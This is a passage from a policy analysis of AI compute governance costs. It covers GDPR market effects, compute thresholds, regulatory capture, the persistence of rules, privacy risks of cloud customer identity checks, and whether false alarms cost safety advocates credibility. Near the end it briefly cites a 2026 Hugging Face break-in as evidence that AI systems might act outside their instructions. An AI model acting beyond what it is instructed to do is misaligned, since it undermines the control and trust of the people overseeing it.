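By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall. They lasted only in advertising, where concentration rose by 25.3 per cent in the first week and was still 6.3 per cent higher at the end of the year. The later journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, keeps the main findings. The first-week figures are the most reliable, because websites had been adding vendors for years and no clean comparison group existed to show what would have happened by December without the law. The rebound may also have occurred because websites stopped worrying about the law, since regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

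Concentration among companies that track mobile app users hardly changed between 2017 and 2020. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) measured it with an index that sums the squares of firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and ten equal firms score 0.1. The index rose from 0.112 to 0.115 when every app counted equally, and fell from 0.071 to 0.067 when popular apps counted for more. This is consistent with GDPR having a short-lived effect on concentration, though comparing two dates can't show what would have happened without the law.

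Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that the missing apps weren't all low-quality. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps.

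Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns replied in a University of Oxford (2022) article that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it cleared outdated apps from its store for the first time in ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop, losing about 10 per cent of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, against 8 per cent before. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies but thought the dates didn't fit. The Oxford reply is convincing about the timing, so the figure of a third is probably far too high. Google was also improving its review of new apps, which makes the fall in entry uncertain too.

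The app study's survey of 650 German app developers doesn't depend on what Google deleted. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law evidently drove out some products, but the survey can't show how many because it reached only developers who were still in business.

Estimates of lost investment also vary. ITIF's *Venture Capital Invested in EU Technology Firms Has Fallen* (2018) cited a working paper on the GDPR's first months, which reported that venture investment in European technology firms had fallen by more than 50 per cent and the number of deals by 18 per cent. When a journal published the study in 2021, AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* put the fall in investment at 36 per cent.

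A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), used deals from 2014 to 2019 and separated investors by location. It found that American investors led 20.6 per cent fewer deals in the EU, compared with deals in American ventures, and that the amounts fell by 13.2 per cent. For European investors the fall was smaller and not statistically significant. The falls were largest for new ventures and those that relied on data. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) estimated the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and found that the effect weakened over time. The method assumes that European and American deals would otherwise have moved in parallel. If American start-ups had an unusually good 2018 for some other reason, part of their success would be counted as a European loss.

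### How much of this applies to computing power?

The GDPR covered almost every firm with a website, while a law that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP covers a few dozen developers. The GDPR also restricted how firms could use their data, which reduced what many of them could earn. Requiring developers to test and report on large AI models doesn't reduce what their small competitors can earn. The GDPR percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of compute thresholds, and probably not even its direction.

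These findings are more useful for customer checks, because the website study suggests that small firms can lose business for reasons that have little to do with their own compliance costs. Websites kept the larger vendors, perhaps because those seemed legally safer. An exporter that must vet a data centre's customers may similarly prefer a well-known operator to an obscure one. Johnson and colleagues also found that websites with few European visitors cut more vendors than websites with many. They suspected that this was because fines depended on worldwide revenue, so a site risked a large penalty for a small market. A chip supplier might drop a single small customer in Thailand for the same reason.

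To illustrate the possible cost of weaker competition with invented numbers, suppose customers spend $100 billion a year renting AI chips, prices rise by 0.5 per cent, and customers rent 0.5 per cent less. They pay about $500 million more for the chips they still rent, nearly all of it a transfer to the providers. The deadweight loss comes from the $500 million of rentals that no longer happen. If 30 per cent of the price was profit above the cost of supply, society loses about $150 million a year. A tenth of that, the share attributed to AI safety in this estimate, is $15 million. The loss from companies that are never founded could be larger, but it is even harder to estimate.

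### Do thresholds put the burden on incumbents?

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that such laws favour small firms by exempting them. This is largely true of the American state laws. California and New York reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For a firm just above that line, a cost of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue. A start-up below it pays almost nothing, so if anything the laws slightly handicap incumbents.

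The reply is weaker for the European Union, which has no revenue test for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra staff, assumed earlier to cost $2.4 million a year, would take 12 per cent of revenue at a developer that earns $20 million a year and 0.012 per cent at one that earns $20 billion. The burden also spreads to smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, because more of them can then train models above the threshold.

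Rules on chips and data centres can favour large operators. The remote-access rule applies according to how much computing power a data centre rents to restricted companies, regardless of its owner's size. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers. A large operator can probably insist on new terms, but a small one with two important tenants may have to accept a refusal and risk losing its chip supply.

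### What does a company's support show?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation, which is then designed and run mainly for their benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake will pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars won't. Economists call the result *regulatory capture*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture needn't involve corruption. For example, officials have to rely on people who have done very large training runs to learn how they work.

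Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and large laboratories backed some further state bills in 2026. Such support shows only that a company expects to be able to tolerate the law, though critics often treat it as a sign of capture. The company's leaders may believe the law will make AI safer, or may prefer a mild law now to a strict one later. The company may also already do most of what the law requires, so that complying costs it little while competitors have to catch up. Under SB 53 those competitors are mostly other large companies, because the law exempts smaller ones from most duties. The law is therefore poorly suited to keeping start-ups out.

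Opposition from large companies is also a poor guide to whether a rule favours incumbents. Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule a "regulatory morass", and chip companies opposed the Chip Security Act. But a rule can hurt one large company and protect another. Limits on chip exports, for example, can reduce Nvidia's sales while sparing an American cloud company some foreign competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that lawyers, media companies, universities and the health-care industry could all try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves from AI. If any of them captured the regulator, it would appear to be standing up to the AI companies.

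The text of a rule is better evidence of whether it favours incumbents than a list of its supporters is. A reader can check who gets an exemption, who asked for it, and whether newcomers must meet a standard that incumbents wrote. The exemption for American companies in the remote-access rule deserves this scrutiny more than SB 53 does.

### Rules that stay

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during emergencies and then shrink, but not to the size they would otherwise have been, because officials keep some of their new powers and the public gets used to them. In Stigler's theory, rules also last because the people who profit from them defend them. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled after the GDPR, and those vendors would presumably not welcome its repeal.

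Higgs wrote mainly about wars and depressions, which end visibly. The danger that compute governance is meant to address may never end so visibly, which would leave no obvious time to repeal the rules.

American bank reporting shows how such duties can grow. Under a 1970 law, the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Half a century later it still hadn't raised that figure, although inflation had cut its value by more than 80 per cent, so the rule caught many transactions it would originally have ignored. A fixed compute threshold would likewise catch more training runs as computing gets cheaper. The government also added reports on suspicious transactions in the 1990s and stricter identity checks after the attacks of September 2001. But money laundering never went away, so this history is better evidence that reporting duties expand than that they outlive their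 purpose.

Chip controls have expanded faster. A year after introducing them, the United States extended them to less powerful chips and to 43 countries, partly to close loopholes, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Chinese companies then rented chips in South-East Asia, and the 2026 rule followed. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Each extension had a reason, but each also led people to look for new gaps.

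Some compute rules, however, were short-lived. The order behind the federal compute reports lasted about fifteen months. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, and nothing replaced it for about eighteen months. The formal repeal removed the country tiers, the privileged authorisations for data centres and the controls on finished AI models, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

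These withdrawals show that a new president can easily remove a recent executive rule that industry dislikes. Nobody claimed that the danger had passed, so the withdrawals aren't evidence that governments repeal rules when it does. No company had yet built a business around the Diffusion Rule's authorisations, so hardly anyone had a reason to defend them. The same document that abolished the rule also introduced the remote-access controls. State laws and the EU's AI Act will be harder to remove, because legislators would have to vote to change them.

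### What persistence adds to the premium

A rule's expected lifetime can affect its total cost more than its annual cost does. Let $C$ be the cost each year, $r$ the discount rate, and $q$ the chance that the government repeals the rule at the end of any given year. The expected present value of the whole cost is

$$V = \frac{C}{r+q}$$

The table uses a discount rate of 5 per cent and a cost of $100 million a year, which is near the low end of the earlier estimate for the safety share of lost chip sales. In the last column, the cost also grows by 3 per cent a year as the rule expands.

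| Chance of repeal each year | Average life of the rule | Total if the cost stays the same ($ million) | Total if it grows 3% a year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 years | 333 | 360 |
| 5% | 20 years | 1,000 | 1,399 |
| 0% | Forever | 2,000 | 5,000 |

A temporary precaution that costs $333 million would cost six times as much if it became permanent, or fifteen times as much if it also grew. Assuming permanence is too pessimistic for lost chip sales, because China will eventually make its own chips or stop buying American ones for other reasons. It is more realistic for reporting duties and customer checks, which cost so little each year that nobody may bother to repeal them.

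Legislators could make rules less likely to outlast their purpose by giving each one an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a decision. This works only if whoever makes the decision takes it seriously. The 2024 cloud proposal relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama declared in April 2015. The emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed it every year for the next decade.

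## What do identity checks and chip tracking cost in privacy and civil liberties?

A company that checks its customers' identities holds files on them. Those files can leak or reach officials without a judge's approval, and either risk may put people off using the service. The 2024 cloud proposal could have exposed millions of ordinary users to these risks. The remote-access rule and chip tracking mostly affect companies, so they reduce privacy much less.

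### What providers would have collected and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would have required more information from foreign customers than a typical sign-up form does. They would have had to give a street address, the places from which they would use the service, and a credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. The provider would also have recorded the IP address, date, and time of each visit to the account. Someone who logged in once a day for three years would create about 1,100 of these records, which would show roughly where they were each day.

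The provider would have had to keep all of this, along with a copy or description of any identity document it had relied on, for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. It would have had to protect the records, for example by encrypting them, and show them only to employees who needed them. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

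If a foreign customer trained a large AI model, the provider would have reported these personal details to the Commerce Department, including the payment information and the record of visits.

### Does checking foreigners mean checking everyone?

One objection is that a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that firms facing large fines would collect too much data. Consumer Choice Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group, shared the objection and complained that online services had never had to run bank-style checks on this scale.

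The text of the proposal mostly supports them. Its introduction says that providers wouldn't have to verify accounts opened by Americans, but would have to collect the minimum information from every prospective customer. The draft regulation was stricter, exempting an account only if the provider had verified, through the same procedures it used for foreigners, that the customer and all the owners were "US persons" (for individuals, mainly citizens and permanent residents).

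It is less clear how intrusive that check would have been. A provider needed only a "reasonable belief" about who its customer was and didn't have to use documents. It might have accepted an American billing address and telephone number. But a foreign hacker with a stolen American credit card would have passed that check, so providers would have had to choose between a light check that is easy to cheat and a thorough one that burdens every customer.

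A thorough check would have been awkward for many Americans. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group in Washington that supported the rule's aim, pointed out that foreign visitors can get American driver's licences, so a licence doesn't prove that someone is a US person. Providers would have needed to see a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. The group expected many providers to keep copies in case of an audit, though the rule didn't require them to keep anything on Americans. It asked the government to make providers destroy the documents promptly, which would remove much of the risk of storing them at little cost.

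Foreign customers had less protection. The group considered two years of storage disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer, with or without reason for suspicion. It also saw a conflict with European privacy law, which often requires companies to delete data they no longer use. The bureau thought its rule fell within the exemptions in such laws.

### Who, how much and what

Compute rules can reveal who a customer is, how much computing it uses, or what it is computing. The fact that a newspaper rents a server reveals little, but the amount it rents might show that it has a large project under way, and the server's contents could expose its sources.

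| Rule | Who the customer is | How much it computes | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks proposed in 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| AI training reports proposed in 2024 | Yes | Yes | In outline |
| Remote-access rule | Yes, including a company's owners | Yes | Sometimes |
| Compute thresholds | The developer identifies itself | Yes | The developer describes its own model |
| Location verification | The chip's owner | Not necessarily | No |

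The answer for the remote-access rule is "sometimes" partly because the rule excludes recommender systems. The National Law Review explains that the exclusion covers only computing used exclusively for that purpose, and a data centre operator can't tell this from a customer's bill. The operator could accept the customer's word, but a nervous one might want evidence.

The 2024 proposal would have pushed providers further toward monitoring their customers. A provider could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran a programme to deter abuse, which might include monitoring accounts for signs of hacking. The government would also have considered whether the provider voluntarily gave investigators forensic information. For some customers, showing a passport once would have been less intrusive than having the provider watch their account.

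Location verification reveals the least about individuals, since the chip usually sits in a company's data centre. Nvidia's software also records when chips are idle, from which a rival could learn that a training run has ended, but that would expose a trade secret rather than personal information. The intrusion on privacy would be greater if a law covered powerful gaming cards, because the location signal would then come from somebody's home.

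### Leaks

In September 2026 an online service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licences, 10 million identity cards and 3 million travel documents. Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* reports that the scans apparently came from IDScan.net, a company that verifies identities for other businesses. The sellers claimed to have been copying new records for over a year. *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver's licenses leak on dark web* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach in which hackers may have accessed customer data.

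The security journalist Brian Krebs found scans of his driving licence on sale. The file held six images, some taken in infrared and ultraviolet light, with a date in June 2025 that matched a trip he had made. He suspects the scans came from a car-hire desk. They ended up in the kind of central store that online checks can also create, though the breach is not direct evidence about online sign-ups because clerks had scanned physical cards.

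Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database* describes a database of about a billion sensitive records, from at least 26 countries, that researchers found open to anyone on the internet. Some of the records looked like the results of customer checks. The researchers linked the database to IDMerit, another verification company, which said it had found no compromised customer data and suggested that the report was an attempt at extortion. Arlazarov's *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* reports that someone appears to have paid overseas support staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to take customer data, including images of licences and passports. Encryption doesn't help much against employees who have permission to open the files.

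A small web host would probably hire a verification company rather than build its own system, so one breach there could expose the customers of hundreds of hosts. The 2024 proposal would have let a provider keep a description of a passport instead of a scan, and a thief can do much less with a description. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expected the IDScan breach to renew the debate over whether companies should store raw images.

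Leaks are the easiest privacy harm to estimate. The Commerce Department's high case involved 1.84 million checks a year. If providers kept each file for five years, they would hold 9.2 million. If 1 per cent of those files leaked each year and each leak cost its victim $100 in fraud and wasted time, the loss would be $9.2 million a year. The retention period, leak rate and cost per leak are invented, and checking Americans too would raise the total. Even so, the loss would probably be well below the few hundred million dollars a year that the checks might cost.

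### Access without a warrant, and other uses

In 1976 the US Supreme Court ruled that a bank customer had no constitutional protection against the government obtaining his records from the bank. The court reasoned that people who give information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it on. It has since made an exception for long-term mobile phone location records, but for many other business records the main protection comes from laws passed by Congress.

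For cloud customers, that law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before it can make a provider hand over a customer's name, address or payment details. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the AI training reports would have forced providers to break this law by sending the same details to the Commerce Department without a subpoena, order or warrant. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human-rights groups, made the same objection in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), and complained that the government hadn't explained how providers could comply with both the Act and the reporting requirement.

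The legal objection is strong, but it applies only to the reports, and the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that the rest of the record-keeping was lawful. The center also feared that the reports would cover almost any large model, since nearly all of them could help a hacker in some way. Their scope would have depended on technical conditions that the government never issued, and a high compute threshold could have limited the reports to a few companies.

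Once the records exist, people will find other uses for them. Some were already seeking other uses in 2021, when the government asked for early comments on what became the 2024 proposal. Many respondents wanted the rule to give police easier access to data about domain name owners, which European privacy law had made harder to get. The Motion Picture Association argued for a definition that covered web hosts and domain name sellers, according to the Coalition. Film studios have an interest in knowing who runs pirate sites. The proposal's limit on sharing would have done little to prevent such uses, because it allowed any sharing that was otherwise lawful.

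### How many bank reports does anyone read?

American banks have had to report on their customers for decades, so we can compare how many reports are filed with how many are used. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial firms filed about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.6 million of suspicious activity, according to the Treasury's financial crimes office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that law-enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5 per cent of the cash reports filed over the previous decade. At that rate, nearly 20 million of the 2023 cash reports would never be accessed.

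A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4 per cent of suspicious activity reports at the banks that kept track. The group wants lighter reporting duties, and its figure leaves out cases where investigators used a report without contacting the bank. In a 2020 survey by the Government Accountability Office, more than 70 per cent of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies had used bank reports in their investigations, which covered drug trafficking and fraud as well as money laundering.

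The bank reports help investigators, but they collect information on a great many people who turn out to be of no interest. Cloud checks would have done the same, but with the advantage that providers would have kept most of their files themselves, while bank reports go into a government database. When the Commerce Department estimated its own workload, it assumed only 500 notifications.

### Journalists, dissidents and self-censorship

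A dissident who rents a server to publish from a country with a harsh government might be safe only as long as no company has a record of their name and address. The Global Network Initiative warned that large stores of customer data would attract hackers and government demands, and that civil-society groups could suffer. Foreign governments could make such demands too, because foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to keep the same records, subject to their own countries' laws.

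The number of people affected depends on which services count. The government meant to include proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic and hide where it came from. The Coalition feared this would cover virtual private networks, which many people use for that reason, and that a broad reading would cover every blogging platform. A blogger might then have had to identify themselves to write about local corruption.

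Few customers are completely anonymous even now, because most providers ask for an email address and a means of payment. But a careful dissident can get around those requirements more easily than a passport check. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected some foreign customers to switch to non-US providers that might be less secure.

Identity checks might also make people who don't need anonymity more cautious. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Visits fell by more than a fifth, although reading the articles is legal. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with surveillance, since public interest in terrorism also changes for other reasons. Showing identification to a hosting company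 is also milder than learning that a spy agency may be watching. The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would give up a website because of a customer check.

### Does a narrow scheme avoid these harms?

Not all industry groups opposed identity checks. BSA, a trade association of software companies, told the Commerce Department that the checks could play an important role if they focused on the most capable AI models. It wanted the department to write separate rules for hackers and for AI.

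This would spare nearly all private individuals. No dissident needs the roughly 750 H100s required to reach the remote-access rule's threshold. The earlier estimate for that rule was based on 6,000 customer reviews a year. If each review covers three owners or directors, 18,000 people are involved, about 1 per cent of the number of checks in the Commerce Department's high case. Under the same assumptions about leaks as before, leaks would cost them about $90,000 a year in total.

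Identity checks may also be unfair to some customers. According to Jones Day, the rule covers companies owned or controlled by individuals in China or another restricted country. A data centre operator in Singapore therefore has a reason to ask where a start-up's founders live and who backs them. The operator may find it easier to turn away a founder with a Chinese name than to confirm that she has lived in Singapore for twenty years. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, but the rule is only weeks old, and rejected customers may never learn why.

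### Why the harm is hard to price

People don't put a consistent price on their privacy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti and two colleagues gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that nobody could link to them or a $12 card that recorded their purchases, then offered to swap it for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, giving up $2, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card would give up $2 to become anonymous. An economist valuing the privacy lost to customer checks would get very different answers from the two groups.

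Part of the loss falls on people who never open an account. If a journalist decides not to publish something because she can't do so anonymously, her readers are worse off too, but don't know what they missed.

These harms have no reliable price, but counting them as zero would be a mistake. They matter particularly if compute governance proves unnecessary, because the records collected can still leak but prevent no catastrophe. Identity checks might still reduce ordinary hacking, although a presidential advisory committee concluded in 2023 that checks on foreign cloud customers were "unlikely" to reduce abuse of American servers. The committee's members come largely from the telecommunications and technology industries, which would have paid for the checks.

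Only a small part of the privacy loss from the 2024 proposal would have been due to AI safety, though, because the order on AI added only the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers.

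## Would safety advocates lose credibility if the precaution proved unnecessary?

People who urge burdensome rules against a danger that never appears may struggle to get their next warning heard. In the benign world, where AI needed no slowdown and caused no misuse crisis, this loss of credibility does harm by weakening warnings about other dangers. Some organisations that warn about AI also warn about engineered pandemics or nuclear war, and officials who think they were wrong about AI may ignore them on those too.

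Most of the evidence on whether people react this way comes from weather and disaster warnings, and it is mixed.

### Research on false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory (*Cry Wolf*, 1984). He warned participants of an electric shock, then cancelled it. When he threatened them again, they tended to show less fear. In one version, three successive warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

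Tornado deaths are more realistic evidence. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 using the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. But the study had no data on what people did when they heard a warning.

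In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But most people didn't notice the false alarms. About 65 per cent rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. People's estimates of how common false alarms were had no significant effect on whether they acted.

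A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, where the average respondent lived in a county with a false-alarm ratio of almost 90 per cent. The county's ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had acted. Both sets of surveys relied on people's own accounts, so neither is conclusive. False alarms probably do some harm, but the harm isn't large or consistent enough to appear in every study.

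The harm is easier to see when false alarms repeat. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington State whose evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but nobody came. Brenda Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), writes that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened. One unnecessary set of chip rules might therefore do little damage to safety advocates' credibility, but they might lose a lot of it by announcing for ten years that disaster was a year away.

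People may also stop responding to warnings because they are tired, even if they still believe them. *Behavioral Fatigue* notes many reports that fewer people leave after several unnecessary evacuations, but suggests that some may stay because evacuating is exhausting. Similarly, a company that has filed monthly chip reports for years could resist a new rule without doubting the people who propose it.

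### Stating the odds beforehand

Advocates can reduce the damage by saying in advance how likely they think the danger is. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested this on 354 participants who had to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some groups got computer advice to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent depending on the group. Half of the groups that got advice also saw the probability of freezing.

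The best rule on average is to salt the roads when the chance of a freeze is at least 20 per cent, because at that point the expected loss from not salting, one-fifth of $5,000, equals the $1,000 cost of salting. Under that rule, 64 per cent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. An adviser whose odds are accurate will therefore often look wrong when the precaution costs much less than the loss it prevents.

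Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent had no significant effect on trust or on how closely people followed the advice. Showing them the probability helped more. Among participants who got advice at the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991, and people followed the advice more closely. Across all thresholds, it raised average trust modestly, from 2.49 to 2.74 on a six-point scale. The participants were students playing for a few dollars, so legislators may not respond the same way. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the study, reached the same conclusion about showing the probability.

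Some advocates of compute governance already say that the precaution will probably prove unnecessary. Winter and Bullock, for example, accepted a 95 per cent chance that the money would be wasted. If nothing happens, these advocates can point out that they expected as much.

Even if safety advocates state the odds, other people repeat the warning without them. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, which summarises a thesis by Mackie, reports that Australians in fire-prone areas were most tired of warnings at the beginning of the fire season. Mackie connected this with unofficial warnings over the winter, such as media reports about the season ahead. AI researchers have even less control over how newspapers describe their forecasts.

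### Three public alarms

In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computer programs stored the year as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people concluded the threat had been a hoax. Their best evidence was that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few problems. But those countries could use corrected software from foreign suppliers, and some of them relied less on computers.

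The engineers who warned about the Y2K bug were right about it. They could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program fail. Some faults survived the repairs. In Sheffield, a program that hospitals used to screen for Down's syndrome miscalculated mothers' ages and gave about 150 women the wrong risk assessment. The forecasts of long power cuts and collapsing banks were much less well founded, but the public remembers them better than the tests that showed the bug was real.

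The American swine-flu campaign of 1976 did more harm. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of influenza, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. The government stopped the campaign in December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control soon lost his job.

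Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's review for the government, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for being too confident on thin evidence and for not planning when to reconsider their decision. The virologist Albert Sabin had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. Storing it would have wasted money, but it wouldn't have paralysed anyone. Similarly, a government can set up chip registries and audits without ordering a slowdown.

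In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another swine flu. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. A 2012 study estimated the true number at between about 150,000 and 575,000, which is comparable to seasonal flu, though more of the victims were young. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money, and journalists found that drug companies had paid some of the WHO's advisers. Fineberg, who chaired the official review, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but his committee faulted the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and for having no good measure of how severe a pandemic was.

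The 2009 false alarm may have left France less prepared for COVID-19. The government had bought 94 million doses of vaccine, used only a small fraction, and faced ridicule for it. Over the next decade it let its stock of surgical masks shrink from about a billion to fewer than 150 million, and it ran short when the pandemic arrived. Budget cuts and a change in stockpiling policy also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the shortage was due to embarrassment over 2009.

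### When success looks like a mistake

The year-2000 repairs are the usual example of the *preparedness paradox*: if a precaution works, nothing happens, and people conclude that they didn't need it. How far they should revise their opinion of the people who gave the warning depends on how well they think the precaution worked. Let $p$ be the chance one first gave to the danger being real, and $e$ the chance that the precaution would prevent a real disaster. If a real danger would certainly have struck by now without the precaution, the chance that it was real after nothing has happened is

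$$P = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e + 1 - p}$$

The table starts from a 50 per cent chance that the danger was real.

| Chance that the precaution would have worked | Chance that the danger was real, after no disaster |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% |

If no disaster happens, people who think the rules were useless will conclude that the advocates were wrong, while those who think the rules worked well will hardly change their minds. Advocates therefore risk more credibility on rules that are easy to evade. If smugglers openly evaded a chip-tracking system for ten years and no disaster followed, few people would credit the system with preventing one.

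Tests and places without the precaution offer better evidence of whether it was needed. Researchers could switch off a model's safeguards in a secure laboratory and see what it does. Cloud companies could record why they turned customers away, and researchers could check whether those customers caused trouble in countries without such checks. None of this would prove what might have happened without the precaution, but it would leave less to argue about. Advocates could also say in advance which results would persuade them that the rules weren't needed.

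### The record of AI warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a similar model in a day for $672.

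Critics still cite GPT-2 as the harmless model that OpenAI called too dangerous to release. That is a little unfair, because OpenAI described the delay as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The delay also lasted only nine months and did little harm. But most retellings leave out this uncertainty, so stating the odds of a risk may not protect safety advocates' credibility if the precaution proves unnecessary.

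Later proposals would have restricted AI development more. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and no laboratory stopped. In a 2024 report commissioned by the State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI proposed making it illegal to train models with more than a certain amount of compute. As an example, it suggested a limit just above what GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had used. Many developers now have better models than GPT-4, and some give them away.

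This doesn't show that the proposals were foolish. The letter asked for time to develop safety rules and didn't predict a catastrophe within six months. It also called for tracking large pools of computing power, which a government could have set up without a pause. Still, a law based on the Gladstone example would by now have blocked many models that proved tolerable, unless officials had kept raising the limit.

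In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to forecasts that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, that year called the idea of imminent human-level AI harmful and said that events had disproved it. Both men had been technology investors. They were criticising predictions of a fast take-off, which many supporters of compute rules had never made, but the public doesn't distinguish carefully between groups of worried experts.

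The loss of credibility had limits, though. Seven weeks after Sacks's post, California's governor signed SB 53. Its reporting duties were much milder than a pause, so legislators may have accepted them as a precaution while discounting the more alarming forecasts.

### How 2026 changed the argument

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 made it harder to call the warnings baseless. The people asking for a pause in 2023 had mostly been outsiders, but the employees' open letter and Anthropic's delayed training run showed that people inside the laboratories, including some who ran them, were now asking for restraint.

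These events support the general warning that AI systems might act outside their instructions. They don't confirm the forecasts of catastrophe, and they provide little evidence about whether licensing chips for Malaysia was a good idea. An advocate who treats the Hugging Face attack as proof of everything safety researchers have claimed will lose credibility if the next few years are calm.

The louder alarm would also do more damage to credibility if it proved wrong. If AI turns out to be benign, the public will remember that the heads of AI companies and their staff raised the alarm, and may believe all of them less. People who already suspect the companies of using fear to advertise their products or keep out competitors will feel vindicated.

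### The cost of staying silent

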